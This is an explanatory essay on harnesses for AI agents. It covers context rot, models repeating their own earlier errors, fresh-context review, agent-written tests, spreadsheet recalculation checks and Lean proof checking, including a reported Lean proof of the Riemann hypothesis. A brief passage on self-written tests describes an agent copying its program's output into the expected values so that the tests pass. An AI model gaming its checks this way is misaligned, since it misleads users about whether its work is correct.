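Writing out more steps also helped. On 20-step arithmetic problems, a model trained to write only a few steps did much worse than the same model inside a harness that checked each step. It caught up once it wrote out 19 or all 20.

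The most realistic test used Qwen3-1.7B on competition maths problems, with its built-in reasoning mode turned off. The model got about 31% right in a single call. In the Branching harness, it wrote many separate solutions, then combined small groups of them into new solutions until only one remained, without using a checker. The largest version made 85 calls and reached 43.6%. The researchers then trained the same model to write out the whole process in one go, using only runs that had ended in a correct answer. The trained model levelled off at around 36%.

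Training more of the student's parameters raised its score by only 2.2 points, and training all of them also made little difference. A student with 4 billion parameters outscored the 1.7-billion-parameter model in its harness. But a 4-billion-parameter model is better at maths even before this training, so its score does not show how much of the harness's procedure it absorbed.

Gai and colleagues also tried Branching on QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model built to write olympiad proofs. Versions with five to seven calls did not clearly help. A version with 40 calls did, but a full record of one run was about 1.4 million tokens, over five times the model's context window, so they could not have trained a student on it.

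### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers models whose number of layers stays fixed while the input grows without limit. For tables up to any given size, a large enough network can answer every route question, so the theorem does not show that agents will always need harnesses.

A model can also avoid this limit with a long enough chain of working, by carrying out the search itself and writing down each airport as it goes. For an input of a million symbols, $\log_2 n$ is only about 20, while current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. The search is even easier for an agent that can run code, because a short program can do it.

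The theorem doesn't fully explain the experiments either. The failing Sokoban and maths students wrote out the whole search or the whole set of solutions, so their working was much longer than the theorem allows. Something else must have held them back, possibly the training method. These students learned only by imitating finished records, a kind of training that did poorly for Kumar and colleagues and for Luo and colleagues. But larger students learned more from the same records, so size also mattered.

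Also, the harness in the proof only records what the model has found and selects what to ask next. These functions help an agent work but don't check whether the work is correct, so the theorem doesn't show whether a model can be trusted to approve its own candidate.

### Distilling a whole harness

Two other attempts to train a harness into a model had more success. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) did this for simple routines, such as drafting an answer and then verifying it. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) did it for complete agent harnesses with their own tools, rules and stored advice. For each of three kinds of task, they developed a harness by studying failures on training examples, then used it to guide a reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol.

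The student, Qwen3.5-9B, worked in a minimal harness with one tool, for running commands. Before each action took effect, the reviewer either approved it or replaced it with a corrected one that the student could have written itself. For example, if the student tried to finish too early, the reviewer could substitute a command that tested the work. The student learned to reproduce the corrected runs and then worked without the reviewer or the special harness.

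| Task | Untrained model, minimal harness | Untrained model, special harness | Trained model, minimal harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Using several apps | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Chemistry | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Average | 23.3% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

On average, the trained model slightly outperformed the untrained model with the special harness. That small lead could be chance, because the spreadsheet and chemistry scores come from single runs on 100 tasks each, and the apps score covers 56 scenarios of three tasks each. The gain over the untrained model without the special harness is too large to be chance. On chemistry, the trained model still trailed the untrained model with the harness, perhaps because that harness supplied knowledge of reactions and a program for testing chemical formulas, which are both harder to learn than a working procedure.

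This doesn't contradict Gai and colleagues' results. Their student could take many steps and run programs, and it learned from a much stronger model's corrections. But the reviewer's strength was not enough by itself. On the chemistry tasks, students that imitated GPT-5.6 Sol's own runs stayed at 12%. Review without the special harness's guidance gave 11%, and review by a model that could see the correct answers gave 15%. Only corrections based on the harness's guidance and made during the student's own runs reached 30%.

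Ye and colleagues also looked for 28 habits that the untrained model showed only with the special harness. On average, the trained model showed each habit on 82.3% of the relevant tasks. It reopened every saved workbook to check it, and it tested its final chemistry answer in 45 of 47 cases. But it fetched all the pages of a long list in only 21 of 53 cases, the kind of lapse that hid the capitalised refunds from the shop's agent. A harness can enforce such a step every time, whereas training only makes it more likely.

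Ye and colleagues accept that their method does not remove the need for a harness. Some of what a harness does, such as managing the context window, is hard to turn into replies that a model could learn to write.

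## What a longer context window fixes and what it does not

A larger context window reduces what the harness has to manage. It may also help an agent catch errors it made because it no longer had the relevant information in context.

### Lost information and wrong beliefs

If each row of the shop's sales file takes 20 tokens, the 4,000 rows take about 80,000. The file would then be too long for a window of 20,480 tokens but would fit in a window of a million. In a long enough run, the owner's request or the record of what the agent had already done could also drop out of a small window. A longer window can prevent all of these failures.

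But the shop's agent would have requested only five rows even with a million unused tokens in its context window. A larger window does not make the agent run a check it would otherwise skip, and it keeps the false assumption about lower-case refunds in context for the rest of the run.

Losing information can greatly reduce an agent's performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. One carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep. The other also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and used *compaction*, which condenses older parts of a long conversation. At the highest reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% in the first harness and 98.6% in the second, at two-thirds of the cost. Lost information therefore caused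 most of its failures in the first harness. However, the games follow fixed rules and respond to every move, so a wrong belief soon shows up, whereas many real tasks give no such signal.

Some runs fail because the context window fills up. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a harness with no context management lost 11 of 45 coding runs this way with Qwen3.8-27B. Two harnesses that condensed the history lost at most one.

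### Why accuracy falls as the input grows

A fact can be in the window and still have little effect on the answer. Chroma, a company that works on search for AI applications, tested 18 models in *Context Rot* (2025), the source of that name for the loss of accuracy as the input grows. The researchers hid one sentence in a long text and asked a question that it answered. They kept the sentence and the question the same while changing the amount of surrounding text, and tested eight lengths and 11 positions for the sentence. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the sentence was less similar to the question.

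Chroma also added sentences that nearly answered the question. For example, when the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, one added sentence gave a professor's advice. One such sentence lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Claude models often replied that they could find no answer, while GPT models were more likely to give a wrong answer confidently. A confident wrong answer is worse for an agent, because the agent bases its next step on it.

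Part of the explanation is *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each token in the context influences the next one. The weights add up to 1, so tokens compete for them. If the evidence has a relevance score $s^*$ and the other tokens have scores $s_j$, the evidence receives the share

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the evidence contributes $e^{s^*}$ = 1,000, and 10,000 unrelated tokens contribute 0.01 each, or 100 in total. The evidence then gets 91% of the attention. Adding three near-copies of the evidence that contribute 900 each would reduce its share to 26%.

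*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested this on five open models with up to 3 billion parameters. Each text contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the same sentence. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time when the statement was surrounded by up to 32,000 tokens of random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when other statements about secret codes filled the same space. Across all five models, the attention left on the original statement explained 35–58% of the variation in how much performance dropped, while length explained 2–8%.

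Nearly all of the collapse in accuracy came from statements that gave the river a different code. Nothing in the text marked one code as correct, so even a perfect reader could only have guessed. In short texts without such a contradiction, accuracy was 97% or higher, even though the texts contained similar statements about other things. The experiment is therefore good evidence that unrelated text does little harm to simple lookup, but weaker evidence about how well models handle a conflict that has a right answer. Length did more harm in Chroma's tests, which may be because the filler consisted of essays and research papers, often on the same topic as the hidden sentence.

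Agents often face conflicting information where one version is correct. For example, the history of a coding run may contain three versions of a function when only the last still exists. *LEAPS* (2026) found that models' recall of facts stayed fairly stable as the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, but they got steadily worse at tracking a changing state.

### Results for current models

One standard test measures this kind of competition. In the eight-needle version of MRCR, a long conversation contains eight similar requests, and the model has to retrieve a particular one, such as the third. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey from March, reported scores at inputs of up to a million tokens of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that model, gives much higher figures:

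| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000 to a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |

Better models have therefore nearly solved this form of context rot, which supports the people who expect them to make harnesses unnecessary.

Tasks that require a model to combine many facts remain harder. In GraphWalks, a model must do a breadth-first search through a large network written out in the context. Its F1 score is high only if it finds most of the right items and lists few wrong ones. According to Agentpedia, a website that cites Anthropic's own figures, Claude Mythos 5 fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, and Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. But Chroma points out that a longer input in GraphWalks also means a bigger network to search, so some of the drop comes from the harder problem, not just the longer context.

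Context rot can also begin well below a million tokens. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 and found that both lost accuracy on inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens. Both also used evidence least when it was near the middle of the text. Chroma found no effect of position in its own test, so this weakness seems to depend on the task.

### When a model's own errors fill the context

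An agent's history contains its mistakes as well as facts. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, cites web agents that completed 40–50% of short tasks but less than 10% of the same tasks after a long history, although the information they needed was still in the window. It also describes coding agents that reread files and repeated failed commands as their conversations grew. The length of the history alone could cause these failures, or the agents could be imitating their earlier behaviour.

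Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran an experiment to separate the two causes. They gave each model a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They then rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

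A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the previous total was 51 when it should have been 52, and the next number was 8, then 59 counted as correct.

Even when every earlier total was right, smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed almost perfect. But the more errors the history contained, the more mistakes even these large models made, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of errors with another error.

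Reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were then as accurate with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Their reasoning never referred to earlier answers, perhaps because reinforcement learning had trained them to produce the right result, or because the harness deleted earlier reasoning from the history. Telling the models to recheck the running total did not solve the problem. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the rechecking filled their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

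Adding numbers is very different from an agent's usual work. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures involved something like self-conditioning. That estimate depends on their judgment of each run, since nobody had manipulated the histories.

Follow-up experiments found similar effects in other settings. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), earlier mistakes in a conversation reduced models' scores by 10–62%, and wrong answers often repeated those mistakes. The mistakes had been picked at random from the available options, so the models were not just returning to answers they already favoured. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that seeing one of their tool calls fail made small models more likely to issue the same call again. Most of this increase came from having the call in the context, and marking it as failed increased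 the likelihood slightly further.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared small coding models that saw their failed program with models that started afresh. Those that saw it scored 6.1 percentage points lower. Adding a similar amount of correct code from other tasks did not lower scores, so the longer prompt did not cause the drop. But at 7 billion parameters the disadvantage disappeared, and models that reflected on the failure did slightly better than those that started afresh. These are small models, and it is an open question whether the strongest reasoning models of late 2026 still show any of this effect. If they do, a larger window has a drawback, because it keeps old errors in view for longer.

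### A bigger window or a shorter history

A harness can keep a model's history short, whatever the size of the window. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two settings of one coding harness with the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The first setting showed the model its full history and stopped the run when the window filled, even if the repair was incomplete. The second began trimming the history when the window was half full. It left the task, the model's replies and the four newest tool results untouched, and cut older results down to their beginning and end, removing more from the older ones. It also warned the agent when it kept repeating a failed command.

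The table shows results on the same 169 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. The test columns give the average share of previously failing tests that the repairs fixed.

| Window in tokens | Tests fixed, full history | Tests fixed, trimmed | Tasks solved, full history | Tasks solved, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 28% | 49% | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 54% | 60% | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 69% | 69% | 102 | 101 |

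With the smallest window, the agent solved 29 more tasks when its history was trimmed. With the largest window and the full history, it solved 59 more, and adding trimming to that made no difference. The larger window clearly helped more here, although Lewis ran the three window sizes at different times, so the comparison between them is less exact. Trimming is still useful when a larger window is too expensive or the model does not offer one. It also helped three other models in the smallest window, without being adjusted for each.

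Trimming probably helped mainly by letting runs continue. With the smallest window, the trimmed runs made about twice as many model calls because the others had stopped. The experiment cannot separate this benefit from the benefit of the warnings. It also provides little evidence about context rot, since trimming only starts at half the window and many runs with the 262,144-token window never got that far.

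In the bottom row, fewer than 1% of runs filled the larger window, so the agent nearly always had its full history available. It still failed 67 of the 169 tasks. Lack of room explains almost none of these failures, though some of the runs may have hit the eight-minute time limit.

Shortening an agent's history can also hurt its performance. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on chains of simple operations, such as updating account balances. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% when the models had the full history, and by half when the harness passed on only a summary of the current state and the most recent turns. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and the tasks were artificial. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more realistic work and found that context compression could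 hurt agents that had to write whole programs.

Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, improved accuracy by showing a model only its most recent turns, on a task that needed nothing older than the last total. Lewis's agent could usually recover what the harness had cut by running a command again. In Mittal's tasks, a model that had made a mistake could no longer look back at the operations it needed to find the error. What a harness removes therefore matters more than how much it removes, and it is often impossible to predict what the agent will need.

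One way around this is to move text out of the context window but keep it searchable. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can drop details, such as why a fix failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for anything missing from the notes.

*Recursive Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to long inputs. The harness keeps the input in a programming environment, and the model writes code to look through it. The model can also call itself on one piece at a time, with a short context for each call. Code alone was enough to handle inputs larger than the window, and ordinary coding agents could do that too. The recursive calls helped most when nearly every line mattered. They let Qwen3-Coder interpret the text line by line instead of relying on keyword searches. In the shop, a search for "refunded"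 would miss the 130 rows with a capital R. A model that read the rows in batches would probably catch them, but the agent would still have to decide that the file was worth reading.

### Reviewing work in a fresh context

These findings suggest that a model should review work better in a new conversation. The reviewer has less text to read, sees no abandoned versions of the work, and has no record of past errors to imitate. It also avoids the bias towards its own work that Khullar and colleagues measured. In the shop, the agent's history contained five tidy rows and a script built on them. A reviewer given only the request, the script and the data file would have to look at the data again, and might look beyond those five rows.

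*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced 30 pieces of work, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions, up to three times each.

| Review | Planted errors found | Share of objections that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
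| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The review in a new session clearly beat a second review in the old one, but its lead over a single review in the old session could be chance. Compared with that single review, it found slightly fewer of the errors but raised fewer false objections, about three per piece of work instead of four. The first version of the paper reported a clear lead over the single review as well. Song withdrew that claim after finding that the lead came from the first of the three runs, and after excluding one set of reviews whose records could not be confirmed as the model's own output.

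Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors. The true rate of false objections may be lower than the table shows, because objections to real errors that nobody had planted were counted as false. As in Tsui's test, a model may also catch planted errors more easily than its own.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalyses these reviews and notes that the comparison with the old session changes two things at once, since the new reviewer sees neither the conversation nor the original request. Including the request seemed to make the review worse, but that difference could also be chance. A reviewer without the request cannot notice a forgotten requirement. If the shop's script counted every sale, it would look fine to a reviewer that had not seen the owner's request to leave out refunds.

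## Tests, recalculation and proof checkers

A tool can provide new information, while a reviewer in a new conversation can only reread what it receives. For example, listing every distinct value in the status column would have shown the shop's agent the capital R.

The information argument against self-review therefore does not apply to tools. Let $X$ stand for everything the model already has, $Y$ for the correct answer and $T$ for a tool's output. Then

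$$I(Y; X, T) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; T \mid X)$$

The last term is how much the tool's output adds to the model's information about the answer. It is positive when the output depends on a relevant fact outside the context window, such as the contents of a file the agent has not read. Even when the term is zero, a tool can help by doing a calculation without mistakes.

The agent still decides which tool to run and what result to expect. The shop's agent displayed the top of its output file and expected plausible names and sums, which the incorrect script produced just as a correct one would have.

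### Tests that agents write for themselves

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. An agent that writes both the program and the test can repeat the same misreading in both. It can also copy the expected values from the program's output. If the shop's agent did this with its script's totals, the test would pass even if the totals were wrong.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied 5,000 runs on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. All runs used a simple harness in which models were encouraged to test edge cases but could choose whether to do so. How often a model wrote a new test file had little to do with how many repairs succeeded. GPT-5.2 wrote one on 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote one on 97.6% and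 solved 63.4%.

Different models have different abilities, so that comparison is weak evidence about the tests. The researchers therefore changed the instructions for four models and ran the same tasks again. They told two to write at least one test file per task and the other two to write none.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks where the model changed its behaviour | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
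|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved tasks is statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same, although 27 tasks went from failure to success and 27 from success to failure.

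The agents that wrote no test files lost only one form of checking. They could still run a project's existing tests or try out a line of code directly, so the results don't show that testing is useless. The two models that stopped writing tests also solved 22 fewer tasks between them, which could be due to chance or to a small real loss. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The experiment does rule out a large benefit from these test files, and Kimi used about twice as many input tokens when it wrote them.

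The contents of the files help explain this. In an average task with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements that print a value and only 5 that compare one with an expected result. The other models showed the same imbalance. A printed value exposes an error only if the model notices that the value is wrong, so much of this "testing" is a model judging its own work with better information. Most of the comparisons required one exact value, so they are useful only if the model knows the right value.

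Tests that models write to reproduce a fault are often wrong. *REAgent* (2026) describes an agent that writes out the requirements of a repair before it writes tests. The paper counts a test as correct if it fails on the original program and passes once the developers' fix is in place. When models wrote tests directly from the fault report, 13% were correct. Writing the requirements first raised this to between 23% and 46%, depending on the model and the benchmark. Even these imperfect tests made the repairs more successful.

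Researchers often measure a set of tests by its *mutation score*, the share of deliberately planted small faults, such as "less than" changed to "at most", that the tests catch. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) examined whether this score predicts how well model-written tests catch real bugs. For tests by 11 models, the score was informative when the program could be assumed correct at the start and the aim was to catch bugs that later changes might introduce. An agent that checks its own candidate program can't make that assumption, because the program may already be wrong. Tests that precisely describe a wrong program's behavior will get a high mutation score, yet they would fail if the error were fixed.

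One remedy is for an agent to state what it expects of its work before starting. *Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reads records of a few long runs, looks for recurring failures and adds checks to an existing harness, keeping only those that help. On command-line tasks, it kept a rule requiring an agent repairing a program to state a property the code must preserve, and write a small probe for it, before its first edit. On memory tasks, it kept checks that compared an intermediate result with the recorded evidence before the agent relied on it. It discarded reviewers that re-examined every finished answer, because they spoiled 9 correct answers and fixed 5 wrong ones on one benchmark, and spoiled 6 and fixed 2 on another. These counts are small enough that the differences could be due to chance, but they agree with the older results on self-review.

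### Recalculating a spreadsheet

A harness can also set which check is run, rather than leaving the choice to the agent. Dastidar's evaluation of Leni, the business-analysis agent from which the formula for checked steps came, reports full counts for one example. It consists of 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks, and a task counts as solved only if every cell in the answer area is right.

The software library that the model uses to edit a workbook can write a formula but cannot compute it. The model may therefore save a formula without ever seeing its result. Leni's harness deals with this in five steps:

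1. Claude Opus 4.6 edits the workbook and saves it.
2. LibreOffice, an ordinary spreadsheet program, recalculates every formula.
3. The harness reads the resulting values back from the file.
4. A small model, trained for this job, compares the values with the task and flags any discrepancy.
5. If there is a flag, Claude Opus 4.6 makes a correction and the small model checks again.

The loop runs at most twice. The full system solved 91.25% of the tasks, against 80.25% for the bare model, a gain of 11.0 points. The recalculation check accounted for 1.5 of those points, or six tasks. The other 9.5 came from better instructions, tools and the rest of the harness, including a step where the model checked its own work.

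Dastidar reports what the check did on the 397 tasks where it ran:

| | Workbook correct | Workbook wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check found no problem | 357 | 32 |
| Check flagged a problem | 0 | 8 |

The check caught 8 of the 40 faulty workbooks (a detection rate of 0.20), and the agent repaired six of those eight (a repair rate of 0.75). There were no false alarms, so the check did no harm, but passing it was only weak evidence that a workbook was correct. Before the check, 89.9% of the workbooks were correct, compared with 91.8% of those that passed.

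The check is limited mainly by its low detection rate. The agent would have solved only two more tasks if it had repaired everything the check flagged. It would have solved 24 more, a gain of 6 points, if the check had flagged all 40 wrong workbooks and the agent had still repaired three-quarters of them.

LibreOffice computes formulas reliably, so the weak part is probably the comparison. Recalculation can show that a cell contains 1,250, but not that it should contain 1,150 because the user wanted refunds left out. The six rescued tasks fit this account, since they mostly involved formulas that gave an unexpected value or cells in the wrong format, both of which show up in the recalculated file. Dastidar suggests that a comparison based on fixed rules would have caught many of the other 32, but nobody had yet sorted those errors by cause.

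Leni was testing its own product, and some of the results should be read with caution. The 80.25% for the bare model comes from a public leaderboard entry that used a three-line prompt. Leni did not rerun the model on the same tasks under its own conditions, so the 11.0-point gain is an unpaired comparison between a whole product and a single model. The six rescues are more reliable because they come from records of one run. But the paper reports that 26 tasks went through the loop a second time after the agent had changed its work, which is hard to reconcile with only eight flags. The check may have had effects that the table does not show.

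### Sound checkers in planning

Leni's check combined a reliable calculation with a fallible judgement. In some fields, a program can make the judgement too. Planning puzzles were an early test case for language models, and the LLM-Modulo loop that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024 came out of work on them.

In Blocksworld, a planning program needs a precise description of every action. To put block A on block B, for example, the hand must be holding A and nothing may be on top of B. Afterwards the hand is empty and A is on B. A checker called VAL simulates the plan from the initial arrangement. At each step it tests whether the action's conditions hold, then updates the arrangement. If a condition fails or the final arrangement is wrong, VAL rejects the plan and the harness sends the reason back to the model. VAL is sound because it accepts a plan only if every check passes.

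With GPT-4 proposing the plans, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of a set of delivery problems. It solved only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, a reworded version of the same puzzle. The checker was also the same, so the difference came from the model.

Stechly and colleagues also found that simply asking the model again after each rejection kept most of the benefit of more detailed criticism. The checker helped mainly by stopping wrong plans from getting through, and as long as it does that, more attempts can keep raising the success rate. Current models would need fewer rounds than GPT-4, but the guarantee that accepted plans are correct does not depend on which model proposes them.

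A simple check can also be sound if its specification is narrow. In a pilot by Afoud and Wu, a model with 8 billion parameters answered questions that required several searches. One check tested whether the proposed answer appeared anywhere in the text the searches had returned. Fixed rules of this kind produced eight of the nine corrections in the pilot, without additional model calls. Without any checks, all ten runs hit a limit before reaching an answer. With checks, eight of ten runs reached an answer and the other two declined to answer. The pilot used only five questions, and the versions with checks also had better loop control, so the checks may not account for all of the improvement. The check against retrieved text will also accept any wrong answer that appears there.

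### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most striking use of a sound checker so far came in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, a function that encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. It states that the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones at the negative even numbers, all lie on one line:

$$\zeta(s) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

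On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the release consisted of a four-page note and Lean source code, without a paper. The code is 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read.

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs as computer code. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the fundamental rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* does this checking. It accepts each step only if it follows from earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules. The check is the same whether the step came from a brilliant idea or a model's lucky guess.

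Readers can still be fooled, especially by code that an AI has written. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that appeared eight days before the release, argues that such code needs further tests before anyone relies on it. The post responds to OpenAI's publication of 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to a passage of the post quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for about 38 of 290 results that had Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a 1960 conjecture in full generality, but the headline theorem in its code is a more limited corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily have believed that Lean had confirmed the main result.

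The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. It went through the four tests that the Xena post had set out:

- **The statement is right.** The proof targets the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same raw proof file.
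- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem that Alpöge proved with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted the raw proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, which matters because Lean has had a bug in its kernel before.

The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the source files could not have interfered. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check on university servers. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axioms matter because a Lean proof can add its own, and an author could use one to assume what needs proving.

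None of these tests measures how confident Claude was. Trust in the result depends on the checkers and on a formal statement that neither Claude nor Alpöge wrote for the occasion. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that statement more than a year earlier. One group therefore defined success in advance, a separate party did the work, and programs written by several other people checked the work against that definition.

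The mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority", arguing that nobody knows a theorem is true until they have studied the proof and convinced themselves. The objection is fair as a point about understanding. Rubinstein's own guide to the proof, a 265-page working draft, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements without proving any of them outright. For now, people can be sure of the result without being able to follow the proof. But this authority is unusual because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the checks, using scripts that Rubinstein published.

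Both sides of the dispute over agents can cite this proof as evidence. Lean and the formal statement already existed in 2025, but the hypothesis remained open until a mathematician had a much stronger model to work with, so the better model made the proof possible. Without the checkers, however, nobody would have had good reason to believe 17 million lines of AI-written code by the following afternoon.

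### When the specification is not what people wanted

Mathematicians have agreed for generations on a one-line specification of the Riemann hypothesis. Most work has no specification that is so short and widely accepted. A checker can enforce a specification perfectly and still accept bad work or reject good work if the specification differs from what people wanted.

A small example comes from software. In *Lean* (2026), de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib into Lean, passed its tests and then proved a theorem about it. For any data smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level,

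$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(\text{data})) = \text{data}$$

This guarantee is valuable because it rules out losing a customer's file. But a pair of programs that returned their input unchanged would satisfy the same equation. The equation does not require the compressed file to be smaller than the original, or other people's software to be able to open it. Anyone who wants those properties has to state them separately or test for them.

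Ordinary tests miss more errors. SWE-bench Verified uses tests that human developers wrote to confirm their own fix for each fault. One task required the program to convert a password to text before passing it on, but the original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used a model to write stricter tests for the code that each fix affected. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the 11,041 patches by 30 leading agents that the original tests had accepted. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) added about a thousand tests to 211 tasks and found a smaller effect, with the success rates of the top ten agents falling by 4.2% to 9.0%. Both projects found many wrong patches that the original tests had accepted, but they strengthened different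 tests by different methods, so the true share of wrong patches remains uncertain.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, partly because many of the tests it had audited did this. For example, a test may require an exact error message that the task description never mentions. Such a test lowers the scores of good agents in a benchmark, but it does more damage in a harness that enforces it, because the agent must keep changing correct work until the work passes or the agent gives up.

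A project's maintainers might also refuse to merge a patch that meets every written requirement. The patch might duplicate an existing function, or hide an error message without removing the cause. Maintainers object because such changes make the program harder to work on later. A test that runs the program today cannot detect that, and few projects write down everything their maintainers care about.

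Outside software, a strict rule can be worse than none. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, built a system that blocks an office decision until the file contains every document the rules demand. A program enforces this, so the agent cannot get around it by arguing. When Salas tested the rule on 30 artificial cases prepared outside the setting it was written for, it blocked every file, complete or incomplete, so a rejection did not show whether anything was missing. The program applied the rule exactly, but the rule was wrong about what makes a file complete.

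Many requests come with no specification. *Saving SWE-Bench* rewrote the detailed fault reports in several benchmarks as short messages like those people send to coding assistants. It concluded that the usual benchmarks overestimate some models' abilities by more than 50% on public tasks and by about 10–16% on a private set. Some of the agents' success on those benchmarks is therefore due to the people who wrote the fault reports. An agent that receives a vague message has to guess the missing requirements, and any test it writes will reflect those guesses.

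### Who checks the specification?

Stronger models could help here as well. A model wrote the stricter tests in SWE-ABS, which caught errors that human developers' tests had missed. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that study a program, write specifications for it and prove theorems in Lean, with almost no human work. On three real codebases, they produced over 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are better evidence than the number of theorems, because a theorem can be true but useless, while a specification that exposes a real bug must have captured something that people wanted.

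Someone still has to decide whether a specification is right. For existing software, this can be done partly mechanically, by checking that the tests accept a trusted solution and reject versions with known faults. REAgent's evaluation used the developers' fixes to judge its tests, but an agent doing new work has no trusted solution to compare with. If it writes the specification, the program and the proof, all three can contain the same misunderstanding, which even a flawless proof will not reveal.

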